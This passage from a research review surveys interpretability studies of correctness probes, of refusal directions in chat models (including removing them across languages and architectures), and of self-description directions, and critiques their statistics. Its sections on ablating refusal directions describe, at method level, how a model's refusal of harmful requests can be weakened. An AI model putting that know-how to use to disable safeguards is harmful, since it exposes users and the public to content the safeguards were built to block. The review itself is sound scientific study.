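The two add up to A − D, the difference between answers that are right and endorsed and answers that are wrong and rejected. When Lu applied each direction to the other subject, the verdict direction predicted the verdict in B and C with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. This pattern held in all four models, even after Lu adjusted for the answers' probability and length. Within a single subject, the correctness direction predicted correctness only for maths in Llama 3.1 8B.

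An AUROC below 0.5 is odd for a direction built to cancel out the verdict. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how confident the model is. If a model is, for example, 95% sure of the right answers it endorses and 75% sure of the wrong ones, A − C still contains a difference in confidence. The correctness direction would then partly track the verdict, and the experiment would not show that the activations lack a separate correctness signal.

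The disagreements are also unusual by design, and Lu does not estimate how common they are in ordinary use. A model has only its own evidence, so when that evidence strongly supports a wrong answer, a probe has little else to detect. If confident mistakes are rare, a probe that tracks the model's verdict will still score high overall. But the probe tends to be wrong along with the model on these mistakes, which are the ones a user most needs to be warned about.

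### Reading the answer instead

Once a model has answered, it may be possible to tell from the text of the answer whether it is right. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. They compared internal probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, including its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

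When two large language models judged Qwen3-4B's answers, the ten features predicted correctness on new kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Adding the activations to the ten features did not help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to spot without looking inside the model. When Villuri and colleagues instead marked answers by matching keywords, the probe reached 0.856 and the ten features 0.870. But keyword matching partly measures the form of the answer, so a probe can succeed by detecting form.

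Four measures of problem difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new problems better than any probe applied before the answer began. Difficulty could therefore account for all of the probes' success in this test.

Villuri and colleagues next removed the clues in the answer by allowing only "yes" or "no". The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. A probe predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

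Most of that information was already in the model's output. A model scores every possible next token before choosing one, and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" predicted validity with an AUROC of 0.887. This was 83% of the probe's above-chance performance, and it required no training. "Yes" scored higher than "no" on every question, but requiring the difference to exceed about 2.9 instead of 0 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

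| Model | Accuracy choosing between "yes" and "no" | AUROC, "yes" score minus "no" score | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

In the larger models, the probe added only about 0.01. The threshold was also badly placed in models outside the Qwen family. Across 90 versions of the prompt in five models from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, accuracy fell as the scores moved further from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93).

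The probe's high scores in this experiment also partly reflect clues in the conclusion alone. With the premises removed, a probe on the smallest model still scored 0.817, presumably because some altered conclusions sounded implausible. Villuri and colleagues avoided this with a task that described a series of moves on a grid and then stated a final position, since no position sounds more plausible than another. On short paths, the probe scored 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the output scores. On longer paths, the figures were 0.581 for the probe and 0.538 for the output scores, so there was hardly anything to detect.

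*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard maths problems. The probe, a small transformer that reads activations from each step of the model's written reasoning, predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. Predictions from eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B. The researchers had decided in advance that a lead below 0.05 would not count as evidence of extra information in the activations, and the probe's lead was smaller than that. However, combining the probe's score with the eleven features predicted correctness better than the features alone.

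Subhnil and colleagues also looked at which failures the probe missed. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some attempts could still have succeeded from every point tested. Others started well, but after some step almost no restart succeeded. In the 8B model, the probe gave the wrong final answer at least a 50% chance of being right in 47% of the first group and 81% of the second, so it missed more of the attempts that had little chance of recovering.

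This blind spot came from the probe rather than the activations. A second probe, trained on the same layers to predict how often the restarts would succeed, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. Neither result has been checked outside Qwen.

### With and without a passage

Many systems look up a passage and give it to the model with the question. The model can be right because it copied the passage, or wrong because it ignored or misread it, so a probe trained without passages may not work on these answers. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) compared Qwen3.5-9B's answers with and without a passage.

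Their detector, BEATRICE, combines the activations at one layer with three other kinds of measurement: the probabilities of the output tokens, the size and effect of what each layer adds to the residual stream, and the pattern of attention between the passage, question and answer. Small networks take different combinations of these as input, and a search on validation data selects a few networks to combine. Liu and colleagues trained the detector on questions that require several facts. They tested it on similar questions and on three datasets it had not been trained on, including NQ, which contains questions people typed into Google. The table gives AUROCs.

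| Test questions | No passage, activations only | No passage, BEATRICE | Passage, activations only | Passage, BEATRICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts | 0.834 | 0.839 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| PopQA | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| NQ | 0.795 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.874 | 0.910 | 0.930 |

Most of the signal comes from activations at one layer, and the other measurements help most on unfamiliar datasets. Scores are higher when there is a passage, perhaps because the detector can then also detect whether the answer matches it. Liu and colleagues found that the attention measurements respond to wording in the passage that directly supports the answer.

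Classifiers that used only the text came within a few points of BEATRICE on familiar questions but fell well behind on the hardest unfamiliar ones. Because one of these classifiers was a fine-tuned transformer, this is better evidence for an internal signal than a lead over word counts. Without a passage, however, asking the model the same question ten more times and measuring how well its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.921 on TriviaQA, compared with BEATRICE's 0.874. This method needs no activations, but the model has to generate ten extra answers per question.

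Liu and colleagues tested which part of the text carries the signal by blanking out the measurements from one part at a time and retraining the detector. Removing the answer's measurements lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 when the model was given a passage and about 0.01 when it wasn't. Removing those from the question or the passage lowered it by at most 0.006. They conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer.

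The same numbers also support the difficulty explanation. In these models, question tokens cannot carry information about the later answer, except through the measurements of how strongly the answer attends to them. If the detector loses only 0.01 without the answer tokens, most of what it uses when there is no passage was probably available before the answer began, as expected if it mainly detects how hard the question is for this model.

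The best detector for answers Qwen3.5-9B gave with a passage also used activations from the model's earlier attempt without one. The best combinations for Gemma 4 did not use those activations, so their value depends on the model. The fused detector performed best overall in both models.

Liu and colleagues used the two detectors in a system that looks up passages only when needed. The model first answers from memory, and the system accepts the answer if its estimated chance of being right is at least 60%. Otherwise it fetches passages and tries again, up to four times. The system gave more exactly correct answers, averaged over six datasets, than the others they tested, and it used fewer than four attempts per question. On the two hardest datasets, a system that averaged more than 13 attempts did better.

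## Is refusal carried by one signal, and is it the same in every model?

The refusals that Kazei studied came mostly from a lack of knowledge. Chat models also decline requests they could fulfil, such as for help with a crime, because their developers trained them to. Research on this kind of refusal began with the claim that a single direction in each chat model controls whether it refuses.

### One direction per model

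The claim that one signal carries refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama lines. At each layer and token position, they subtracted a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction, and for each model they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

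Adding this difference of means to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. Armstrong and colleagues later used nearly the same method to induce refusals in 10 of 11 models.

These experiments show that one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, but they don't rule out other directions that would do the same. Later studies dispute the claim that there is only one.

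The experiments also don't show what the direction represents. The two sets of instructions differ in harmfulness, and chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests, so the difference of means could represent harm in the request, the coming refusal, or a mixture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and Sun (2026) have since separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

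### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions using gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, instead of averaging activations. They trained a direction so that adding it would make refusal more likely, and removing it would weaken refusal without changing the answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, adding the trained direction induced refusals more effectively than adding the difference of means.

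The difference of means also seems to contain more than refusal. Removing it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8 percentage points in all seven models tested.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that affect refusal. They described each region as a cone, which contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the edges b₁ to bₙ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested them one by one. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions affected refusal. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone had less and less effect, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones.

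A cone does not by itself mean that refusal has several signals. Suppose refusal depends only on the projection onto one direction u, which lies in the middle of a five-dimensional cone:

u = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅) / √5

Each edge then has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with u, and every other direction in the cone has a higher one. Adding any direction in the cone therefore also moves the activation along u, so adding enough of it will cause a refusal.

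Removal is a stricter test because, if an activation has a signal of strength s along u, removing its component along b₁ still leaves s − s/5 = 0.8s. A single underlying direction is therefore hard to reconcile with the finding that removing any one direction in the cone also weakened refusal.

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing the first doesn't change the projection onto the second at that layer, but a later layer might detect the first and add a matching amount of the second, which would make them steps in one process. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between the difference of means and a trained direction at right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

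They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. By penalising such changes during training, they found several directions that nearly met this condition and affected refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction tended to have less effect than the earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of removing several of them partly added up, which suggests that they capture different aspects of refusal.

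But independent directions may still feed the same decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two signals exceeds a threshold. Removing one signal leaves the other unchanged, so the two pass the test for independence, but the model still has a single refusal decision. In that case, Arditi and colleagues would be right that refusal is one decision, and Wollschläger and colleagues would be right that it has more than one independent input.

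A search through thousands of dimensions may also find directions that change the output but that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues checked for this by constructing input texts that changed the activations along one of the independent directions. This shows that text can change activations along that direction, but texts built for the purpose are weak evidence that ordinary prompts do. The researchers also acknowledge that training every direction on the same target replies may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

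### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues compared 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six types concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that are beyond the model's abilities or treat it as a person. Two more cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last covers harmless requests that sound harmful. For each type, they computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that do not.

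In Gemma, the directions for two refusal types typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Values around 0.5 are hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts for ten of the 11 types from one shared pool. If the average for the harmless prompts and the averages for two refusal types were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The difference vectors from the harmless average to the two refusal averages would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the two types were no more like each other than either is like the harmless prompts. It is more informative that directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for missing abilities or missing information.

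Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each set. The table gives the percentage of each set refused after steering, for five of the 11 directions.

| Direction taken from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
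| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions have the same main effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The style of the refusals did depend on the direction. Steering with the "person" direction made the model stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

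The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because differences between directions cannot show when the model refuses nearly everything. The direction for incomplete requests is an exception, with a much weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen at the strength used.

Removing a direction revealed larger differences between the types of refusal than adding one did. Removing the general safety direction weakened safety refusals, but many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types affected all of them, as expected if they share a component. These results agree with the cone example, in which adding a direction hides differences that removing it reveals.

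To explain the shared effect, Joad and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. For each type, they calculated how much more often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered:

difference = share of refused prompts with the feature − share of answered prompts with the feature

They kept the ten features with the largest difference for each type. A small core of features recurred across types, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Steering along the average of a type's ten features again made both models refuse more requests of all kinds, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. On this account, every refusal direction combines a shared core that makes the model refuse with more specialised features that shape the wording.

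However, it is unclear what the core represents. A language model described many of the shared features as responding to harmful or illegal requests, but it described some of them in terms of harm in one dataset and ability in another. These features may represent something broader than harm, such as a request the model should not fulfil, or the descriptions may be unreliable. Steering with only the shared features, and then with only the specialised ones, would test the account more directly than counting overlaps.

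### The same direction in other languages

Translation is a useful test because it changes nearly all the words of a request but keeps its meaning. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless instructions from English into 13 other languages. They computed a refusal direction for each language within the same model.

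The refusal directions from different languages were nearly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced the share of harmful requests it answered to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Directions also transferred between languages in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shared vocabulary cannot explain this result, since English, German and Thai have few words in common and Thai has its own script. The directions could still reflect the topic of the requests, which stays the same in translation.

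Yoruba was the exception. Without steering, the three models answered 57–83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with at most 10% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced the share of requests it answered from 58% to 28%, a much weaker effect than in the other languages. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

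One proposed explanation for why refusal is less reliable outside English is that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in the activations. This separation was measured with the silhouette score, which is higher when points are close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22, which fits the explanation. But Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, even though Llama answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% of those in German, so the score does not predict well when refusal will fail.

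In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have little training data. The experiments used only Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and affected refusal in the other languages, though only weakly in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova had taken the English direction. It was most similar to the English direction at layers 35 to 40, so Bashkir may have a refusal signal that appears later in the model. The Tajik direction was closest to the English one earlier, at layers 20 to 25.

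Ivanova also tested the directions in the opposite role, by removing them and measuring

effect = (share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

An effect of 1 means no refusals remain, and 0 means no change. The Bashkir direction had an effect of 0.01 on English and about 0.26 on Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language. But the published percentages imply that the Tajik direction partly worked, with an effect of about 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian. On requests in Bashkir and Tajik, the measure is unstable because the model refused so few of them to begin with.

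These directions may be weak because of the method used to find them. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues, who kept only harmful requests to which the model was likely to reply with a first token typical of a refusal. They chose these tokens for each language by looking for openings that distinguished the model's replies to harmful requests from its other replies. In a language where the model answers about 90% of harmful requests, those openings may be poor signs of refusal, so the filter may keep many requests that the model answers. The English direction still made the model refuse more than half of the harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages, but it seems to lack a reliable link between recognising a harmful request and producing the refusal signal.

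Poor translation could also weaken that link, since a garbled request may not seem harmful. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

Two other studies found transfer between languages in less common settings. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports results in English and Chinese that suggest the two languages share refusal features in LLaDA, the model that fills in masked tokens. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied harmful tool calls. Tool calls are commands a model uses to act in other programs, and a model can issue a harmful one even while refusing in words. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a direction found in five languages reduced harmful calls in Arabic, which was not one of the five, by 22 percentage points.

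### Has anyone moved the vector itself?

Arditi, Wollschläger, Joad, Wang and their colleagues got all these results across model families by computing new directions in each model they tested. The results show that many families have directions that affect refusal, but do not establish whether those directions correspond to one another. Testing that requires moving a direction from one model to another.

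Refusal directions are easiest to compare between a base model and the chat model trained from it, because the two share the same axes. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Chat training may therefore strengthen an existing signal instead of creating a new one.

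Copying a vector between unrelated models is much less promising. The study of LLaDA applied that model's refusal direction to Llama 3 8B without any map between the two models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) cites this as a case where the direction did not transfer. This is expected if each model has its own arbitrary axes.

A learnt map can do better, but success means less if the texts used to fit it include harmful and harmless requests, because the map can then learn where the receiving model's own refusal direction lies. The same concern applies to the best refusal result of Armstrong and colleagues.

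Bonás and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps only on harmless inputs. They moved directions for harmful tool calls from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, including from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, and report that the interventions still worked. Their directions also have a clearer label than a difference between harmful and harmless requests. Every request was harmful, and the direction depended on how often the model responded with a harmful call, so it reflects what the model did and not simply whether the request was harmful. The main limits are that both models in each transfer belong to the same family, and that a harmful tool call is not quite the opposite of a refusal.

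Bosco and Srinivasan tried to transfer refusal directions between much less similar models, from transformers to other architectures. They transferred directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention. They also transferred the Llama direction into RWKV-6 and into Zamba2, which combines Mamba layers with attention.

Falcon-Mamba's activations contain information about harm that surface features of the wording do not reveal. On harmful and harmless prompts matched for structure and length, a classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe on the activations reached 0.99. Amplifying the probe's direction did not control refusal, but amplifying the difference-of-means direction did.

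Bosco and Srinivasan transferred the refusal direction with a rotation, which can turn a model's whole activation space but cannot stretch it. A rotation can turn any direction onto any other, so a successful transfer does not prove that the two models share a representation. They argue that it does, because a rotation has no freedom to create a refusal direction. Because they fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, it too could learn the receiving model's own refusal direction from that contrast.

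Pairing activations from different prompts instead lowered a transferred Llama probe's AUROC in Falcon-Mamba to 0.33. But mismatching the pairs also removes the information about which activations come from harmful prompts. A better control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt. If the transfer still worked, the shared label would be enough to explain it.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba either to fit a map from Llama or to compute Falcon-Mamba's own difference of means, then tested both directions on a kind of harm absent from those prompts. The direction mapped from Llama had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.05 higher at every sample size. With false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, it detected 74% of the harmful ones, compared with 63% for Falcon-Mamba's own direction. A map that merely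 reproduced the difference in those few prompts should not have done better, so the Llama direction must have added some useful information. The experiment tested how well the direction detects harm, not whether it controls refusal.

The evidence that the carried direction controls refusal varies by model. In Falcon-Mamba, removing the carried direction weakened refusal about as much as removing the model's own, while removing a random direction carried through the same map had no noticeable effect. In RWKV-6, the random direction had more than half the effect of the carried one. In Zamba2, the effect was large in the Mamba layers, but the results for the attention layers were inconclusive.

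Bosco and Srinivasan also found that the most useful directions came from what a layer is about to add to the residual stream, such as the attention output in a transformer. Directions taken from the residual stream itself often produced broken text when amplified. But Arditi and colleagues steered 13 models with residual-stream directions. The results may differ partly because of how strongly the directions were applied, since Bosco and Srinivasan found that residual-stream directions worked within a narrow range of low strengths.

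In Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, the same vector had statistically similar effects whether it was added to a layer's output or to the residual stream. A researcher working with a new architecture would still have to search for the best place to read refusal, but would have more freedom in where to steer it.

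## Is there a signal for a model describing itself?

Chat training teaches a model how to talk about itself as well as what to refuse. If a user asks a chat model whether it enjoys music, it will usually reply that, as an AI, it has no feelings.

A direction in a model's activations that separates self-description from other text could represent the topic of computers, a first-person style or a habitual disclaimer. A much stronger claim is that a model's words about itself depend on its activations at the time. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, claims to have found both a direction for self-reference and words that vary with the activations.

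### One word in two settings

Dadfar asked models to write 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing (called "pulls") in a single reply, starting from the question "What are you?". These replies are full of words such as "loop", "surge" and "shimmer".

To find a direction in Llama 3.1, Dadfar compared activations for the word "glint" in self-describing text and in scenic text. The activations were very similar within each setting (cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.97) but less so between the two (0.53). The word itself cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both settings. But attention brings in information from earlier tokens, all of which differed, so the direction could represent a contrast between writing about computation and writing about scenery.

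Dadfar then projected 40 new prompts onto the direction, 20 that called for introspection and 20 that did not. The two groups were 4.27 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed. The only prompt where the groups overlapped was about the design of computer processors and used the word "processing" often, so the direction seems to respond partly to computing vocabulary. Dadfar reports no text-only baseline for this test, and a classifier that looked for "you" and "your" might have done as well.

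The steering experiment used 200 replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Half the prompts were neutral about whether the model has any inner experience, and half were "deflationary", stating that it only matches statistical patterns. Dadfar added the direction at layer 5 of 80 for half the replies in each group and measured the density of introspective words.

| Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
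|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13.84 | 16.59 |
| Deflationary | 10.50 | 13.55 |

Steering had an effect of d = 0.59 across both prompts, and changing the prompt from neutral to deflationary had an effect of d = −1.17. Dadfar concludes that framing matters about twice as much as steering. The gap is much smaller in the density itself, where the deflationary prompt removed 3.34 points and steering added 2.75 or 3.05. The d values differ more because d divides each change by the spread within groups, and the steered replies evidently varied more.

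At higher steering strengths, an explanation of photosynthesis, a recipe and a piece of code still contained at most two introspective words. The "glint" direction produced first-person description, while five random directions, tested only in the 8-billion-parameter model, produced third-person analysis. The "glint" direction was also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

These controls suggest that the direction can add an introspective style to text that is already about the model. They do not show that the model needs the direction to describe itself. Subtracting the direction from the smaller model's activations made the text incoherent but no less introspective, and Dadfar did not ablate it.

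### Do the words follow the activations?

For the second claim, Dadfar generated 50 unsteered replies with the 70B model, counted words from several groups in each and measured the activations at layer 5. One measure was autocorrelation, which is high when the activation at each token resembles the one before. Replies with more words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular" tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). The count of these words accounted for about 19% of the variation in autocorrelation between replies.

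Dadfar also had the model write 25 descriptive texts about things that loop, including roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges. These contained about 39 loop words each, compared with 4.4 in the self-examinations, but the correlation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the link is specific to self-reference.

Dadfar used the same control and rejected that conclusion for "surge" and related words. The number of these words correlated with the length of the longest activation at 0.44 in self-examinations and at 0.60 in texts about waves, crowds and electricity. These words apparently go with large activations whatever the text is about.

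The conclusion about "loop" depends on the difference between 0.44 and 0.05, which Dadfar did not test. A correlation can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups do not differ significantly. Fisher's test converts each correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, and divides the difference by its typical error:

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

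Substituting r₁ = 0.44, n₁ = 50, r₂ = 0.05 and n₂ = 25 gives (0.472 − 0.050) / 0.258, or about 1.6, and a p-value of about 0.10. The difference may be real, but these data are not enough to establish it. With only 25 descriptive texts, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from −0.35 to 0.44. If the true correlation in descriptive text were also 0.44, a test with that sample size would have about a 40% chance of failing to detect it.

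The significance of these results also depends on how many comparisons are counted. Dadfar corrected for nine tests, and all nine remained significant. But the paper also describes at least three pairings that did not hold up, such as "pulse" with slow changes in the activations. In Llama alone, five groups of words and six measures allow 30 pairings, of which one or two would pass a 5% test by chance. Multiplying the p-value for "loop" by 30 to correct for all of them gives 0.06, just above the 5% threshold.

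Dadfar replies that the word groups came from an earlier study of other models, and that the pairings followed from what the words mean. The second claim is plausible for the pairing of "loop" with autocorrelation. However, the paper also describes the groups as clusters that emerged in Llama's and Qwen's own replies, and Dadfar did not register the pairings in advance.

As a further check, Dadfar tested ten ordinary words, including "the", "and" and "system", against five measures. Of the 50 correlations, 16 were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce two or three. Most of the 16 involved a measure that grows with the length of the text, and Dadfar then divided that measure by the number of tokens. But "pull", the method's name for an observation, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop" did.

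Dadfar explains this by saying that "pull" tracks the dynamics of the output by design, which could also explain the result for "loop". A reply that keeps to the numbered format for longer repeats itself more, which could raise autocorrelation, and has more room for loop words. For example, if the counts of "loop" and "pull" correlated at 0.8, holding "pull" constant would reduce the correlation between "loop" and autocorrelation from 0.44 to 0.22, which would not be significant in 50 replies.

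Dadfar gives two answers to the concern about length. The first is that deeper self-examination produces longer replies, so length should not be held constant, but this assumes that the replies reflect self-examination. The second, better argument is that the descriptive texts showed no correlation, even though they were longer and contained nine times as many loop words. However, a correlation depends on how much texts vary within a group, not on their average length. If the descriptive texts were all about equally long, length could not produce a correlation among them.

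The two groups also differed in format. The self-examinations were numbered lists, while at least some of the descriptive texts were essays. Asking for 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster would separate the effect of subject from the effect of format. Dadfar used the numbered format for a forest at dawn, but only to show that the replies contained no introspective words, not to measure activations.

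### A looser match in Qwen

Dadfar repeated the word counts on 50 self-examinations from Qwen 2.5-32B and found three other correlations. The counts of "mirror" and "expand" words each correlated with slow changes in the activations, and the count of "resonance" words correlated with the length of the longest activation. The table adds Fisher's test to the published correlations.

| Model | Words | Self-examination | Descriptive text | z | p |
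|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Loop | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Surge | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.9 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Mirror | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Expand | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Resonance | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

The correlation for "mirror" is the best-supported result in the study. It differs clearly between the two kinds of text and hardly changes when Dadfar uses ranks instead of raw counts (0.57) or adjusts for length (0.60). The correlation for "expand" falls to 0.30 with ranks, so a few extreme replies account for much of the original correlation.

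Dadfar presents the Qwen result as a replication because words correlate with activations in both models, but a replication would normally test the same pair of word and measure again. Qwen also used the word "loop", but the three correlations Dadfar reports for Qwen don't include one between "loop" and autocorrelation. If any word may be paired with any measure, there are many chances to find a correlation in a second model. It is also unclear why "mirror" should go with slow changes in activations, so that correlation is weak evidence that Qwen's words describe its processing. Dadfar did not look for a steering direction in Qwen.

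In the 9 February 2026 version of the paper, Dadfar says that the method identifies a "circuit" for self-referential processing in Llama. The version submitted the next day uses the more cautious term "direction". Dadfar has published the data and scripts, so others could check the role of "pull", but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### The chat template changes the voice

Dadfar's framing effect shows that the words around a question can change how a model describes itself. The format can have a similar effect even when the question stays the same. In *As a Language Model* (2026), Maczan compared answers with and without a chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that a program places around each message to show who is speaking.

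The study covered eight chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and their base versions. Maczan prompted the base models in plain text and the chat models both in plain text and in the chat template. Each model answered 40 prompts ten times in each condition, which gave 9,600 replies. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each reply disclaimed inner experience or abilities ("I'm just a language model") and whether it claimed them ("I feel", "I wonder").

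| Replies to prompts about the model | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

In all eight chat models, the template made disclaimers more common and claims of experience rarer. Chat training raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points without the template, and the template added another 17. Maczan calls the template a switch, which is too strong for disclaimers because much of the increase came from training.

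Replies without a template may also not be self-descriptions, because a model given plain text may continue it as a story instead of answering. One of Maczan's examples from Gemma 2 9B begins with "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", which could be the model's account of itself or a line for a fictional machine. Maczan checked the marking on 87 replies and reports perfect agreement for disclaimers and high agreement for self-reference in general, but gives no figure for claims of experience.

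For three of the chat models, Maczan computed the difference between the mean middle-layer activations when the model was disclaiming and when it was not. The table shows the percentage of replies with a disclaimer after adding or subtracting twice this difference.

| Model | No template | No template, added | Template | Template, added | Template, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
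| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 53 | 52 | 70 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 65 |

Steering a model without the template made it give disclaimers at least as often as adding the template did. Maczan concludes that the template acts inside the model like adding a fixed vector. The match is only limited evidence for this, because any intervention that increases disclaimers could reach the same rate at some strength. A more direct test would compare the disclaimer direction with the change in activations when the template is added.

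The control, a random vector of the same length, had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered disclaimers by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered them by only 10 points, so the reduction in Qwen may have little to do with which direction Maczan subtracted. Adding the disclaimer direction raised disclaimers by 30 points, which is more convincing because the random vector lowered them. However, Maczan tested only one random direction per model, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/2. Maczan also tested steering on the same kind of prompts used to find the direction, and apparently on the same ten prompts.

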